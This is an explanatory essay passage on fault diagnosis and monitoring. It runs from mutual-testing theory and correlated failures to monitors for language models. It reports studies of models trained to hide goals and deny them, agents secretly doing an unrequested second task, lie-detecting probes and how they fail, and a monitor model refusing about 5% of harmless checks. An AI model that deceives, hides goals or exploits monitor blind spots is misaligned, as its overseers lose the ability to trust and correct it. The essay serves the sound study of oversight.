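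Suppose that unit A reports B as faulty, and B reports A as faulty. The fault may be in A, in B or in both, and repeating the tests will not show which. A third unit settles the question, provided that at most one of the three is faulty. If A is the faulty one and each unit tests the other two, the verdicts are:

| Tester | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Verdict on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | anything | anything |
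| B | faulty | – | working |
| C | faulty | working | – |

B and C report each other as working. If B were the faulty unit, C would be working and would have reported B as faulty. The same reasoning rules out C, so A must be the faulty unit. This conclusion holds only if at most one unit is faulty. If B and C were both faulty, they could give the same reports about a working A.

A system whose units test one another needs at least 2t + 1 units to locate up to t faulty ones. With only 2t, each half could report its own units as working and the other half as faulty. Either half could then be the faulty one, because faulty units can report anything. Each unit also needs at least t testers, since with fewer, the unit and all its testers could be faulty.

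Fewer tests are enough if units can be repaired one at a time. Five units in a ring, each testing only the next, cannot always locate two faults at once, but they can always locate at least one. A technician can then replace that unit and run the tests again. Each round takes five tests, whereas locating both faults at once takes ten.

Engineers still use this theory, called the PMC model after its authors' initials. *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs* (2026), for example, applies it to a family of networks. The theory also assumes that whoever reads the verdicts is working correctly. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) describes later versions in which each working unit collects the verdicts and makes its own diagnosis, but a user who asks one unit for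 the result still has to know that the unit is working. Another version allows a working unit to make mistakes when it tests, which is more realistic for language models.

When a language model and its only monitor disagree, the user needs a third source of evidence to know which is wrong.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 1% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). If a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, those shared misses come to 0.1% of faults. The remaining misses are independent and coincide on about another 0.008% (0.009 × 0.009). Both checkers then miss about 0.11% of faults, about eleven times the rate for fully independent misses.

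In a risk handbook, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls the shared fraction beta. A third checker with the same shared weakness would lower the total only from 0.11% to 0.10%. Halving beta would lower it to 0.06%, so money is better spent on reducing what the checkers share than on adding a third checker.

Shared causes can be hard to see in advance. The NRC describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, which had both motor-driven and turbine-driven emergency water pumps. The different drives should have kept one cause from stopping both kinds, but both had packing (the material that seals a pump's shaft), and it failed in both. The handbook also warns that components from different manufacturers can have the same design.

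The same problem arises in software. Three programs that do the same job can vote, so that two outvote one with a bug, but this works well only if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

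Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one overlooked that three points on a straight line can form an angle of zero as well as 180 degrees. The shared mistakes were not confined to one university, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

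A second program would still have helped a great deal. Based on the counts, the average program failed on 702 inputs, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Joint failures were thus 54 times rarer than failures of a single program, though 36 times more common than they would be if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than assumed in theory, not that it fails.

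Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce faults that cause joint failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't establish independence at very low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a joint failure.

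### Errors that language models share

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Developers also use one model to check another. How well both practices work depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common between accurate models than between inaccurate ones. Better models may therefore be worse at checking each other than their accuracy suggests.

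Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer counted as correct was the one chosen by a majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For n judges with average correlation r, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), which is 2.2 for these nine models. Adding more equally correlated judges could not raise this number above 2.6.

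All nine panel members were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share, although Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

Mathematics problems avoid that doubt because their answers are easy to check. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Estimating this rate from how often pairs of models fail together gave only 2.3%. Measuring shared errors two models at a time will therefore underestimate how often a large group fails together.

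Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effects of accuracy and independence. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.28, the first term, the rate at which both would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, is 4%. The second term, which the correlation adds, is about 4.5%. Both checkers therefore accept about 8.5% of false claims, more than twice the independent rate. In this example, making the checkers more accurate would reduce both terms, while making them more different would reduce only the second.

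Choosing a monitor from another developer has limited benefit. Across 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it did not fall when the researchers used another method to read the models' judgments. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models gained most from a checker in a different family. However, their comparison included models checking their own answers, while Gorbett and colleagues used claims that neither model had written. Much of the benefit Lu and colleagues found may therefore come from models not checking their own work.

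Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72, they must both be wrong about the same claim. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs of claims to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method can't detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so two models that never contradict themselves may still share many errors.

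### When a built-in check is enough

Computer memory can check itself without a separate monitor. Take four data bits, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and add three check bits, each of which is 1 if the data bits it covers contain an odd number of 1s:

- **Check a** covers the first, second and fourth data bits and is 0.
- **Check b** covers the first, third and fourth and is 1.
- **Check c** covers the second, third and fourth and is 0.

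If the third data bit flips to 0, the recalculated check bits b and c no longer match the stored ones, but a still does. Only the third data bit is included in b and c but not in a, so the memory can flip it back. If just one check bit doesn't match, that check bit is the one that flipped, so the memory can also diagnose errors in its own check bits. Server memory commonly adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which is enough to correct any one flipped bit and detect any two.

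This works because the likely fault is known and small, the check runs whenever the computer reads the data, and a flipped bit does not disable the checking circuit. It would work less well if one cause flipped several bits of the same word. Designers therefore often place the bits of a word far apart, so a stray particle that disturbs neighbouring cells flips one bit in each of several words.

### Monitors for machines

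The simplest separate monitor is a watchdog timer, which restarts the computer if the main program doesn't reset it regularly, say once a second. The timer doesn't need a model of the fault, but it should have its own clock, because a fault that stops the main clock would otherwise stop the timer too. The program should reset the timer only after every essential task has made progress. When Remote Agent stalled on Deep Space 1, some threads were stuck while others kept running, so a watchdog that any running thread could reset might not have detected the stall.

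Comparing the outputs of two programs catches wrong answers as well as missing ones. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its flaps and slats (movable surfaces on the wings). If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could still land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. A disagreement between two units doesn't show which one is wrong, but in both systems one response was safe either way. An aircraft's main flight controls can't just disconnect, so they need at least three units and a vote. Duplicates running the same software add little protection against a bug, as the Ariane 501 failure showed.

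The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a simple backup instead of a vote. A complex controller runs the machine, and a small, thoroughly verified one takes over before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from.

Suppose the tank from the earlier examples overflows at 5 metres, its pump can add at most 130 litres a minute, and the backup controller needs two minutes to stop the pump. In the worst case, with the outlet blocked, the water rises 13 centimetres a minute. If the monitor checks the level once a minute, the pump could run for up to three minutes after the water reaches the switching level, raising it another 39 centimetres. Switching to the backup at 4.6 metres therefore leaves just enough room. This works whatever the cause of the high level and however complicated the main controller is.

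The guarantee still depends on the level gauge. If both controllers use a gauge that reads 41 centimetres low, the backup takes over at a true level of 5.01 metres, after the tank has overflowed. A separate float switch would protect against this because it does not rely on the gauge.

People can recognise faults that no designer listed, as the ground team did when Remote Agent stalled. But they need time, useful data and clear instructions. Hitomi's operators received hours of abnormal telemetry and still did not save the satellite. When a fault can do its damage in seconds, people can help only if an automatic response, such as safe mode, first gives them time.

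### Monitors for language models

The most independent check on a language model's work is often to test the result. Someone can run a program to check a claim that it works, or look for an article that the model cited. The outcome doesn't depend on what the model has learned, as long as the model can't edit the test and the test covers what the user needs. Much of what people ask for, such as advice or a summary of a dispute, can't be tested this way.

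A second model can check the output for mistakes or false claims, but its judgements need checking too. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) compared such a scorer with the tested model's admissions when asked afterwards whether it had said anything it believed was false. An audit of 104 transcripts found that 23% of the scorer's flags for false claims were wrong. In another 2,768 transcripts, the model admitted a falsehood where the scorer had flagged none. A check found that 795 of these admissions named a verifiable falsehood and 1,973 did not. To find each falsehood the scorer missed, a user would have had to look through more than two unsupported admissions.

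A monitor that reads the written reasoning has more evidence to use. In *Did you lie?*, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained models to behave in a hidden way and deny it. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared). Three methods that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. The comparison favoured the judge because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

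The third option is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. To make one, researchers collect true and false statements, record the model's activations for each, and fit weights that give the false ones higher scores. Probes take little compute to run, but their published results can be fragile. A 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. If 1 answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 7% of that probe's alarms would be correct.

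Better training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents secretly working on a second task. After each step, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

They also calculated the model's self-report from the probabilities it gave to the two answers to the same question. At a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe on each of the three largest models caught more of the steps taken after the agent began the second task than the self-report did. It also caught more than a second model reading the transcript, by 25 to 28 percentage points on one agent.

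A false alarm rate of 1% per step is high for long tasks. If an honest agent takes 50 steps per run and false alarms are independent, about 40% of its runs will contain at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same steps they used for the test, so the false alarm rate on new work could be higher.

Self-report did better when the question was whether a model had a hidden goal. Across eight models trained to deny such goals, its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for one of the best probes. Seven of the eight came from the *Did you lie?* study, where older probes had done much worse. But this form of self-report uses the probability of an admission, not the words the model writes. All the answers were denials, so a user who saw only the text would have learned nothing.

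Instructions can raise a model's detection rate without making its report more useful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) told models to acknowledge any hints in their questions. The models acknowledged every hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

### Choosing between self-report and a monitor

The case for self-report is that an outside reader can't detect some states. Two of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models gave the same denial of the same goal, but one was lying and the other was telling the truth, so a monitor that read only their answers couldn't tell them apart. Most users of commercial models can't read activations either, whereas asking a question takes almost no effort. A model may also mention a doubt that nobody thought to monitor, and developers can use confession training to make such admissions more likely.

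A separate monitor is useful because a fault in the system need not affect the monitor. For example, a prompt that persuades a model to deny a mistake does not change a program's test results. A monitor also works when the model has not detected a fault, which is when self-report is least useful.

Some outside monitors have less of this advantage. A lie-detecting probe has its own mechanism, but its evidence comes from the network it is judging. If the model believes that its faulty code works, there is no lie to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional company to business customers and deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials at a false alarm rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model was talking to a free user. They suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal of promoting the company when talking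 to free users.

A second model avoids that dependence but may share the first one's errors. For instance, a monitor trained to repeat the same political falsehoods would not flag them.

The value of a separate monitor depends on how many faults it catches beyond those the model reports itself. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tasks contain an error and the model's own report reveals 20 of them. Two monitors each catch 30 of the 50 errors, and each raises a false alarm on 48 of the 950 tasks without errors. The first monitor catches 18 of the 30 unreported errors, while the second catches only 12 because more of the errors it detects were already reported.

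If an undetected error costs $100 and investigating an alarm costs $20, the first monitor prevents $1,800 of losses for $1,320 of extra work (66 alarms). The second has the same detection rate but prevents only $1,200 of losses for $1,200 of extra work, so any running costs would make it lose money. A developer can measure this difference before buying a monitor by planting errors, excluding those the model reports, and counting how many of the rest the monitor finds.

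### Who checks the monitor

A monitor can fail, and so can anything that checks it. In the *Telling FIBS* tests, Claude Opus 5.5 gave no verdict on about 5% of the harmless steps because it or its provider's software refused the request. Counting refusals as alarms would rule out a 1% false alarm rate, while ignoring them would miss any fault in a refused step.

This does not require an endless series of monitors. Suppose that a machine has a dangerous fault on 1 day in 1,000, and its monitor is out of order on 1 day in 100. If these failures are independent, the machine is faulty and unmonitored on 1 day in 100,000. A second, equally reliable and independent monitor would make that 1 day in 10 million. But if a power failure causes the dangerous fault and disables every monitor on 1 day in 50,000, adding monitors on the same supply cannot reduce the risk below that, so the only improvement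 worth making is to separate the power supplies.

The monitor does not have to be more reliable than the machine, or as sophisticated. It can be simple enough for engineers to verify, as in the Simplex design, and its owner can periodically introduce faults to check that it still detects them, much as technicians proof-test a valve. It can also send a regular signal, so that a missing signal counts as an alarm. Someone still has to read the result, and that reader has to be assumed reliable, as in the theory of units that test each other.

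### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes argue that it is logically impossible for a system to fully diagnose itself, and cite Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute. The argument usually starts by supposing that there is a checker, H, that can determine for any program and any input whether the program will eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops.

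When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's output is "stops", and it stops if H's output is "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

An outside monitor that is itself a program has the same limit as self-diagnosis, because the argument doesn't require H to be part of the system it checks. H could run on another computer and come from another company, and D would still defeat it, because D needs only a copy of H. A theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a particular word.

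Both can avoid the limit by returning "unknown" in some cases, accepting only programs of a restricted kind, or checking something easier. A watchdog timer, for example, checks only whether a reset arrived in the last second, not whether the program will ever stop.

An outside monitor has one advantage in principle, which is that it can detect when a computer will never stop. A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no input and makes no random choices, it must stop or repeat a state within 2ⁿ steps, so if it is still running after that, it will never stop. An outside counter can keep track of the steps, while the computer has no memory to spare for counting them. But for a computer with only 100 bits of memory, running at a billion steps a second, the count would take about 40 trillion years.
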